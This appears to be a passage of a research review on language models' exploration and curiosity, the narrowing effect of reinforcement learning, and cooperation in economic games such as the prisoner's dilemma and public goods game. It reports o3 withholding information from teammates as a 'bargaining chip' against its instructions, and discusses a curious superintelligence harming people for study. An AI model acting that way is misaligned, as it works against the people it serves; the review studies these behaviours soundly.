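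In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used invented objects, which makes it less likely that models succeeded by recalling answers from training. Players tested combinations of four objects to learn which ones switched on a machine, and whether any one of those was enough or all were needed together. When all were needed, which was the harder rule, 34 of 51 people found the complete answer. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 trials, GPT-5 mini in 15, DeepSeek's reasoning model in 8 and its ordinary chat model in 1. Samiei and colleagues stress that the models searched less efficiently than the best people, but the researchers had selected those people for their success. When GPT-5 succeeded, it used about 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for all the people who succeeded.

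These results suggest that more capable models generally explore better, but tasks with traps break the pattern. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, told models to find the best solution they could in a limited number of queries. In one task, the model looked for a narrow peak on a hidden curve with many lower peaks. In another, it searched a tree in which some branches started well and then stopped improving. In the third, it set true-or-false variables to satisfy hidden conditions. The table shows scores after 36 queries, as a share of the maximum:

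| Player | Hidden curve | Tree with traps | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano, reasoning | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Simple search program | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Without the reasoning mode, the largest of the three models did best on the hidden conditions and worst on the tree. Reasoning lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. On the hidden curve, a program that used 80% of its queries on scattered points before refining the best one beat every model. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that models often committed early to a mediocre solution. They did not test human players, who might have made the same mistake.

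Models also commit early when choosing partners. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had models delegate 50 tasks in a row, each to one of two partners. They tended to settle on one partner, sometimes the worse one, within a few rounds and keep it.

More exploration can also lead to worse results. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents could spend noisy measurements on new candidates or on re-testing promising ones. Reasoning shifted them towards new candidates, and their final picks got worse, mainly because the candidates they found were worse.

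Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may avoid some of these failures. Greater ability seems to improve exploration in several games, but not consistently across all of them.

### Choosing what to learn

The instructions in all these games gave the model a reason to explore, so a model could do well without showing interest in anything it wasn't asked to find out.

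*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing curiosity by letting players set their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Players then took a surprise test on all the potions. The 175 people received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes, yet they worked through the potions and got 64% of the test right on average.

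GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3 32B brewed the correct potion more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they tended to repeat an easy potion they had already solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro cycled through the potions much as people did and scored almost perfectly on the test. Asking the models to reason step by step changed little for GPT-5 and Qwen3, although it narrowed the gap between game and test somewhat, and it made Gemini repeat itself even less.

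GPT-5 and Gemini are both highly capable, so capability alone can't explain the difference between them. The people may also have explored partly because they were bored with brewing the same potion, and a text model has no obvious equivalent of boredom.

Another way to measure curiosity is to look at the questions a model asks in conversation. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, found that only 17% to 28% of the questions models asked in four collections of conversations were meant to uncover gaps in knowledge, assumptions or alternatives. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter test, which gives the model a plain statement, such as one about football rituals in Brazil, and checks whether it asks for information. A reply that begins "I'm intrigued" and then lists facts about Brazilian football doesn't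 count. This rule is sensible because post-training can easily teach a model to sound interested. But post-training can also teach a model to ask questions because raters like them, so even a real request for information doesn't show why the model asked.

### Checked answers and the range of attempts

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers could make models explore less, because it reinforces approaches that have already succeeded. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

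Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 98% chance of solving the second, while the trained model will solve only the first.

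*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern on several mathematics benchmarks. Trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the pretrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a plausible reason. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no correct solution to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach.

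*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), however, cites experiments in which training occasionally produced correct solutions that the pretrained model had not reached. It argues that training first reinforces steps the model already tends to take, which narrows its range. If training continues long enough, unlikely but promising steps can become more probable and widen that range again. The curriculum paper argues that training with a curriculum, or a chosen order of problems, can also extend what a model can solve. Starting with easier problems could give the model some successes to build on.

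The evidence for narrowing is stronger for standard training, but narrowing doesn't seem inevitable. It depends on which problems the developer chooses and how long training lasts. Pass@k counts only correct answers, so it can miss the variety in a model that tries many approaches and fails with all of them.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed to make its AI safe by making it as curious and truthful as possible. He argued that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He considered the other planets of the solar system, even combined, less interesting than humanity.

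In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. A geneticist who is genuinely curious about what a gene does may breed thousands of flies without it and dissect them, with no concern for their welfare.

Musk's argument is strongest against extinction. An AI that wanted to keep learning about people would lose that chance by killing them all, and it could observe some things about a civilisation only if nobody interfered with it. But this protects humanity only while the AI still has something to learn and no better use for the resources people use. Even then, it might need only a small population, or prefer to see how people behave under extreme conditions.

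Developers have rewarded curiosity in several ways. A reward for learning progress falls to zero for anything the agent has finished learning about, which would include people if it ever understood them fully. A reward for rare states encourages the agent to put people into situations they have never been in, whether or not they like it. A reward for raw prediction error is as high for static as for anything else equally hard to predict. None of these rewards includes a term for people's wellbeing, so a developer who wants a curious AI to protect people has to add that goal separately.

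## Testing language models in economic games

Researchers often test how a language model treats others by having it play games that economists designed for people. The table describes five of these games and gives the human averages used as benchmarks in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026).

| Game | Rules | What people do on average | What it mainly measures |
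|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides some money, and the other has no say | Give away 28% | Giving |
| Ultimatum | One player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing | Offer 40%, reject 16% of offers | Fairness |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0 | Cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the study | Cooperation, and reciprocity if the game repeats |
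| Public goods | Players keep their points or put them into a pot that grows and pays everyone equally | Contribute 50% in the first round and 15% in the tenth | Cooperation, and reciprocity if the game repeats |
| Trust | One player sends money, which the experimenter multiplies, and the other decides how much to return | Send 50%, return 37% of the amount available | Trust in the sender, reciprocity in the receiver |

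Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) explain in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* that a player in the dictator game who cared only about money would give nothing. But about 64% of people give something.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a rejection shows that someone will pay to refuse an unfair split. Offers are harder to interpret. *Social preferences across different populations* points out that proposers may offer a fair share because they fear rejection. But people give away 28% when nobody can reject the split, so fear probably explains only part of the 40% they offer in the ultimatum game.

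Sending money in the trust game can be an investment. If the experimenter triples the money, a person who sends 10 can expect about 11 back. Returning money is better evidence of reciprocity, because the receiver gains nothing by it in a single game.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs as well as the players. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. In one-shot games, the risk of being the only cooperator best explained differences in cooperation. In games with a limited number of rounds, the temptation to exploit a cooperator explained them best.

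None of these games isolates strategic skill, so Bin Tareaf added one that does. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 if the request is one point below the other player's. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People most often choose 17.

### One round of a public goods game

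Four players have 20 points each, and every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each player.

- If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 points and each player ends up with 32.
- If nobody contributes, each keeps 20.
- If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the free rider gets 44.

A player who contributes a point therefore loses 0.6 points. The other three players gain 1.2 between them, so the group gains 0.6. A player who valued the others' points half as much as its own would be indifferent between contributing and keeping the point, since 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

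A selfish player might contribute in early rounds to encourage the others. Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr found that half of the people they tested contributed more when others did, while about a third contributed nothing regardless of what the others did. This mixture can explain why contributions usually decline, because the first group gives less after seeing the second group give nothing. It also makes the last round a better test of generosity than the first.

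### The SILICA audit

Bin Tareaf's set of tests, called SILICA, compares models with people, then checks whether the results hold after changes that should make no difference. It covers twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 9,115 runs. Bin Tareaf decided in advance how close a model's results had to be to people's to count as a match. For public goods contributions, for example, they had to be within 10 percentage points.

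No model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell within the human range. Ten of the twelve models cooperated in 73% to 100% of rounds, and the other two in 7% or less. The human range is only a rough guide, though, because average cooperation rates in individual experiments with people have varied from 5% to 97%.

In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the tenth. Seven models had increased their contributions by then, three contributed the same as at the start and one contributed less. Even the first-round matches may be weak evidence that the models behave like people. Qwen3-14B, for example, contributed exactly half of its points in both the first and last rounds, which could simply reflect a tendency to split amounts in half. A short program that based its contributions on what others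 had done came much closer to the human pattern, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%.

People contribute more when they can pay to take points away from free riders. In four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, the option to punish instead lowered contributions in the final round, by up to 53 percentage points.

The most damaging result came from swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma prompt. This lowered Llama-3.1's cooperation by 40 percentage points and Qwen3-14B's by 58, from 85% to about 27%. Because 27% is within the human range, even the finding that no model behaved like people depends on which action was listed first. The order effect also strengthens the suspicion that some pretrained models in *CoopShift* looked cooperative because they favoured the first option.

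Only 8 of 71 changes of this kind, which left the information the same, had a significant effect. Changes to the content of the prompt, such as giving the model a selfish personality, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before choosing lowered its cooperation by 99 points. A model might reasonably respond to a change of content, but a study that used only one version of the prompt would still have described the model very differently depending on which one it used.

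### Recall or calculation

To test whether models recall published experiments or calculate their answers, Bin Tareaf altered the payoffs so that copying the human result would lose points. In the altered ultimatum game, players still divide 100 points, but a responder who rejects an offer gets 40. A model that calculates its own gain should reject any offer below 40, while one that recalls the human experiments should reject only offers below about a third of the total, as people usually do. Only offers between about 33 and 40 points can therefore distinguish recall from calculation.

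Most models never proposed such offers, so Bin Tareaf gave every responder the same nine offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points. R1-Distill, the only model in the group with special training in reasoning, was also the only one of the twelve with the right threshold. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points, a pattern that looks like recall of the human threshold.

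Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. It was more likely ignoring the payoffs than being generous to the proposer, who kept 90 points when it accepted 10. When the same model was the proposer in the ordinary game, it offered only 22% on average.

In an altered prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earned more points whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game, but here defecting could only lose points, so the model had probably learned to defect in the last round without learning why people do it.

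SILICA tested twelve models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so its results don't cover leading commercial models. Among the twelve, size made no consistent difference to how closely models resembled people.

### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the units, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should behave the same way at every scale. In the earlier reciprocity model, for example, cooperation was worthwhile when w was greater than c/b, and multiplying both b and c by 1,000 leaves c/b unchanged.

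In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models each play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, for 10,000 games in all. They multiplied the payoffs in each game by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompt described the payoffs as penalties and told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish.

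The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points more a model cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative than when the prompt called it selfish. "Small" means no penalty was above 1.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", small penalties | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
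|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. GPT also became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen became slightly less so. The average cooperation rate across the five models hides much of this, since it varied by only 15 points.

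The negative numbers are strange, since they mean that models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. The models may sometimes have misread the penalties as rewards. At the original scale, a player who cooperated got a penalty of 10 if the partner defected and 2 if the partner cooperated. A player who defected got 6 if the partner defected and 0 if the partner cooperated. Cooperating gave the larger number in both cases, so a selfish player who mistook penalties for rewards would always cooperate. The Arabic and Chinese prompts even told the models to maximise their reward. Han and colleagues confirmed that their program scored the choices correctly, but acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the models understood the dilemma. Misreading alone wouldn't explain why the scale mattered. They suggest several possible reasons for that, including that models rarely see payoffs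 below 1.

### Fixed and changing partners

In the rescaling experiment, all five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, which is some evidence against reciprocity. Changing the partners is a more direct test, because reciprocity is worthwhile only with a partner the player will meet again.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in every round in both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

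These models don't seem to have cooperated to get something in return, but the evidence is weak. Each model played only one 100-round game per condition, and Gao and Raffo ran no significance tests. In the changing-partner condition, they simply told the model that its opponents would change and paired it with an agent that had no memory. They called the options blue and yellow to hide the nature of the game, but the prompt listed blue, the cooperative option, first. Given the SILICA result, a preference for the first option could explain some of the high scores.

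### Choices without real stakes

A person who gives away half of £10 goes home with £5 less, but a model loses nothing by giving away half of 100 points, because the points exist only in the prompt and don't affect its parameters. If training on ratings has rewarded generous answers, the game provides no incentive to answer differently.

Real stakes and real partners can affect how even people play these games. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 37 papers and found that proposers offered a smaller share when there was more money to divide. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, combined 162 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and found that people send less in the trust game when their partner is simulated.

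For a model, the closest equivalent to a real stake is reward during training. When Piche and colleagues rewarded each model for its own points during training, the models ended up defecting. Their initial choices were therefore a poor guide to what they would do once points affected their reward.

Deployment also differs in that an agent usually acts for somebody else. If it negotiates a price, a generous offer comes out of its client's money. Niszczota and Antoniou ran two experiments with 2,658 people in total and found that participants judged dictator-game splits less appropriate when a language model made them on a person's behalf than when the person did. A model that gives away half in the laboratory might therefore be wrong to do so when deployed. It might also treat outsiders badly when instructed to get the best deal for its client.

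Real tasks also rarely come with a table of payoffs. An agent first has to notice that its actions affect someone else, which the rules of these games already state. A more realistic test would give the agent a job to finish and let it discover that helping an outsider uses up its time or budget.

### A checklist for judging a study

- Did the researchers vary the wording? At a minimum, they should swap the order of the options, give them neutral names and change the units of the payoffs.
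- Did they use unfamiliar payoffs? The most useful versions make the published human result a losing choice.
- Did the model face several kinds of opponent? Two copies that both favour the first option can look like perfect cooperators. Adding a partner that always defects and one that reciprocates helps to show whether the model responds to how others treat it.
- Did they repeat the runs? A hundred rounds of one game are not a hundred independent results, because each move can influence the later ones.
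- Did they test competence separately from cooperation, as Yadav and colleagues do? A simple way is to ask the model what each player would get from every combination of choices.
- Did they give a reason for calling the behaviour prosocial? The reason should rule out other explanations. For example, concern for others is a more plausible explanation if the model still contributes in the last round and gives more when the others gain more.

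## Whether larger or more capable language models are more prosocial

A company's newest model is often larger than its predecessor, better at most tasks and more likely to write out its reasoning, and the company has usually changed the post-training too. If the new model is also more generous, any of these changes could be the reason. Size is the number of parameters and capability is how well a model performs, so a small model with better training can be more capable than a large one. The amount of reasoning can vary even within a single model, since many models can answer either directly or after pages of reasoning.

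### Comparing sizes within a family

The fairest comparisons of size are between models in the same family, which have the same developer and broadly similar training. Bin Tareaf tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all with reasoning mode off.

| Parameters | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Public goods contribution, first round | Public goods contribution, last round | Ultimatum offer |
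|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| 14 billion | 85% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 95% | 15% | 0% | 49% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest model looks selfish and the three larger ones look cooperative. In the public goods game, the smallest model gives everything and the largest ends up giving nothing. Both games measure cooperation, so these results don't fit a general tendency for cooperation to rise or fall with model size. Some of the irregularity probably comes from the prompts, since the order of the options strongly affected the 14-billion-parameter model.

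*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested many more models, 25 from seven developers, in 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, and most games lasted ten rounds. The options had random letters as names and appeared in random order, which removes one weakness of the Qwen3 figures. Developers rarely publish the sizes of commercial models, but names and prices usually indicate which of two models is larger.

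| Smaller model | Larger model | Cooperation, smaller | Cooperation, larger | Same types of opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.1% | 38.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | 1.5% | 6.3% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.0% | 70.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 71.5% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | 38.5% | 53.7% | No |
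| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.8% | 56.2% | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.8% | 70.4% | No |

Most of these models reciprocate, so how often they cooperate depends on their opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheap ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies. Unlike Opus, Haiku therefore had to play against GPT-5 nano, which almost always defected.

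Affonso's figures make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5.1% of the time after its partner had defected. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 90.4% and 4.1%. Haiku's partners cooperated in about 50% of rounds and Opus's in about 73%. From the second round onwards, that works out at 37% cooperation for Haiku and 67% for Opus. If Haiku's partners had cooperated 73% of the time, Haiku would have cooperated in

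0.73 × 68.5% + 0.27 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

of rounds, so about half of the gap disappears. This may be too large a correction, because a tit-for-tat partner cooperates more with a player who cooperates, and Opus partly earned its better partners.

In all four pairs of models that faced the same types of opponent, the larger model cooperated more. But the differences between Sonnet and Opus are much smaller than their margins of error, so the evidence for an effect of size comes mainly from small OpenAI models. Affonso suggests that larger models can represent more of the cooperative norms in their pretraining text. Or they may be better at reciprocity. GPT-4.1 mini cooperated 63% of the time after its partner cooperated, compared with 35% for nano, but both cooperated only about 6% of the time after a defection.

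### Helping when it costs nothing

A model that defects in a social dilemma may be unwilling to cooperate, or it may just be playing well. To avoid this ambiguity, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a simulation in which helping others costs the helper no money. Ten copies of a model work for an invented company for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them at the start. Each copy always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information. A copy can ask others for what it lacks, send what it has (keeping the original) and submit finished tasks. It earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for sending information. The prompt tells every copy to maximise the revenue of the whole group.

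A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits tasks immediately completes about 204 tasks. Ten copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while ten copies of OpenAI's smaller, less capable o3-mini completed 50%.

Yadav and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous replies they prefer. Across eight models, the correlation between this rating and output was 0.16. They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, but eight models are too few to show this. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction is possible. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 in four studies out of five would take about 29 independent models. Four of the eight came from OpenAI,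 and related models, like related species, are not fully separate evidence. The rating also reflects how much people like a model's replies, which post-training on human ratings tries to increase directly.

Output depends on skill as well as willingness to help, so the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automated requests, a program asked for all the information any copy needed, and the model decided whether to answer and when to submit tasks. With automated replies, the program answered every request truthfully, and the model made the requests and submitted tasks.

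| Model | Normal output | Requests automated | Replies automated | Requests answered in the normal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 66% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
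| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% |

The output figures are shares of the simple program's output. An answer rate above 100% means copies also sent useful information without being asked.

o3 did almost perfectly when others' help was guaranteed and very badly when it had to provide the help. The notes it wrote to itself each round support the explanation that it was holding information back. About 39% of them contained phrases about withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One note described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the model had no reason to bargain. When the researchers paid a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best procedure also helped, raising its output to 63, so part of the problem was a failure to turn the goal into actions.

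The case against o3-mini is much weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the normal version, so it probably doesn't withhold habitually. With automated requests, it still answered 77%, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks it could complete, down from 95%. Only 0.1% of its notes explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining. The volume of automated requests may have distracted it from its own work. GPT-5 mini also submitted a smaller share in this version, even though it answered more requests. The test therefore doesn't isolate willingness to help, because a model can also fail by not submitting tasks it could complete.

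Comparing the two Gemini models could lead to the opposite mistake, which is to see greater helpfulness in the more capable model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output was normally 48 percentage points higher than Flash's. Automating requests reduced the gap to 13 points, because most of Flash's difficulty was in asking for what it needed.

### Differences between developers

In Affonso's cooperation games, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Strategic skill varied much less. The standard deviation was 6% of the mean for coordination scores and 11% for depth of strategic reasoning, compared with about 52% for cooperation, calculated from the published averages. Differences in strategic skill therefore seem unlikely to explain the differences in cooperation. However, models that cost about 30 times as much per trial scored no better on the skill tests, so the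 tests may be too easy or too crude to separate strong models from weak ones.

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, explaining more variance than size, reasoning or generation. The supplementary table cited for this claim gives only averages and ranges for each developer. Calculating the developer's share of variance from the 25 published averages gives about 40%. Sorting 25 models into seven groups at random would account for 25% on average, and the difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). Dividing the models into the frontier group and the cheaper group accounts for 36%, but those two groups also faced different opponents, so this figure can't be attributed to capability either.

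Differences between models from the same developer are better evidence. All the models in the next table faced the same types of opponent, and each row is ordered from oldest to newest.

| Product line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "mini" models | GPT-4o mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 mini: 6.3% |
| Google's "Flash" models | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |

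Newer models in both lines are generally more capable, yet cooperation fell by 44 points in one line and rose by 48 in the other. Something other than general capability must have caused at least one of these changes. Post-training is the most likely explanation, though the companies also changed their pretraining data and model designs, and outsiders can't see which change mattered. (Affonso overstates one consequence, writing that a buyer who upgraded from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". On the published figures, it defects about twice as often, in 94% of rounds instead of 50%.)

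Capable models also differed in their behavior at the end of a game. The prompt specified ten rounds, so nobody could retaliate after the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to 1.5%. These drops fit the idea that capable agents cooperate only while it benefits them, as the high-scoring students seemed to do in the longer prisoner's dilemma. But Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56% of ninth rounds and 57% of tenth rounds, while people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

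Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have led Claude to value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that the model may just not have reasoned backwards from the last round. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. Opus 4.6 mostly did whatever its partner had just done, and a model that kept doing this until the end would cooperate about as often in the tenth round as in the ninth. Even so, Opus 4.6 and Gemini treated the last round very differently, although both are highly capable.

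### Reasoning before answering

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four models with counterparts that reason before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are about an earlier generation.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributions to public goods | Share given in the dictator game |
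|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

The reasoning version was less generous in all twelve comparisons. But reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had also been through extra training, so thinking first was not the only difference within those pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because users could turn extended thinking on and off in the same model. With thinking on, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by only 4 points and its contributions to public goods by 6. The training that teaches a model to reason may therefore matter more than the reasoning itself.

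Another experiment by Li and Shirado seems to contradict this. They had GPT-4o work through a public goods decision in steps, without changing the model. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly but only 33% of the time after 15 steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in a published five-step example, the last step included ensuring self-interest. A model that follows that step is adopting a selfish goal as well as thinking for longer.

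Reasoning made little difference in Affonso's repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. One plausible reason is that reasoning about a one-shot dilemma shows only that defecting gives the higher payoff, while reasoning about a ten-round game also shows that a partner may retaliate.

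Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a group will discover the benefits of cooperation, though. When Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of a public goods game, groups of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points and groups of o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but each additional o1 lowered the group's total. Li and Shirado told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain", so o1 had less reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds than the students, who knew there was a 75% chance of another round.

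Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, each with 20 tokens per round. In every round, each copy chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one whose members could not. The table shows the models' average contributions in these tests, which were run in early 2025.

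| Model | Type | Tokens contributed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No reasoning mode | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | No reasoning mode | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No reasoning mode | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | No reasoning mode | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 |

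Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, which supports Li and Shirado's finding. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning longer made a model more selfish. The high-effort result comes from a single run, however.

Larger contributions also didn't always leave the group better off. The high-effort copies of o3-mini each earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they could have earned by neither contributing nor punishing. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target, and these copies punished more relative to rewarding than any other model in the study. GPT-4o mini contributed slightly more than GPT-4o but earned less, at 41 tokens per round compared with 48.

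A model's rank in one game is also weak evidence of its general character. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model here, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 20% of the time, less often than 20 of the other 24 models. DeepSeek-V3 contributed over 70% of its tokens here, but cooperated in only 3% of Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The games and prompts differed in many ways, so a simple ranking of models from selfish to kind would depend heavily on which study it was based on.

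### Why newer models defect in one-shot games

Reasoning models no longer seem to cooperate less than non-reasoning models in one-shot games, because newer models of both kinds defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas. In the basic one-shot versions, both large and small models defected throughout, with or without reasoning.

This doesn't show that newer models are less kind. Tewolde and colleagues mention that the models were told to pursue selfish goals, so defecting was also what the instructions called for. Several older models had cooperated despite similar instructions when one option was called "Cooperate". Newer models may be better at following such instructions, or less influenced by an option's name. Either change would make them defect more in this test without making them care less about other players.

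Newer models do cooperate when cooperation benefits them, as Affonso's repeated games also suggest. Tewolde and colleagues added four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Besides repetition and reputation, they tried two others:

- Mediation lets players hand their decision to a neutral program whose rules everyone knows.
- Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

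Their prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract can make cooperation the better choice. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose both agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must give that player 2 points. The defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

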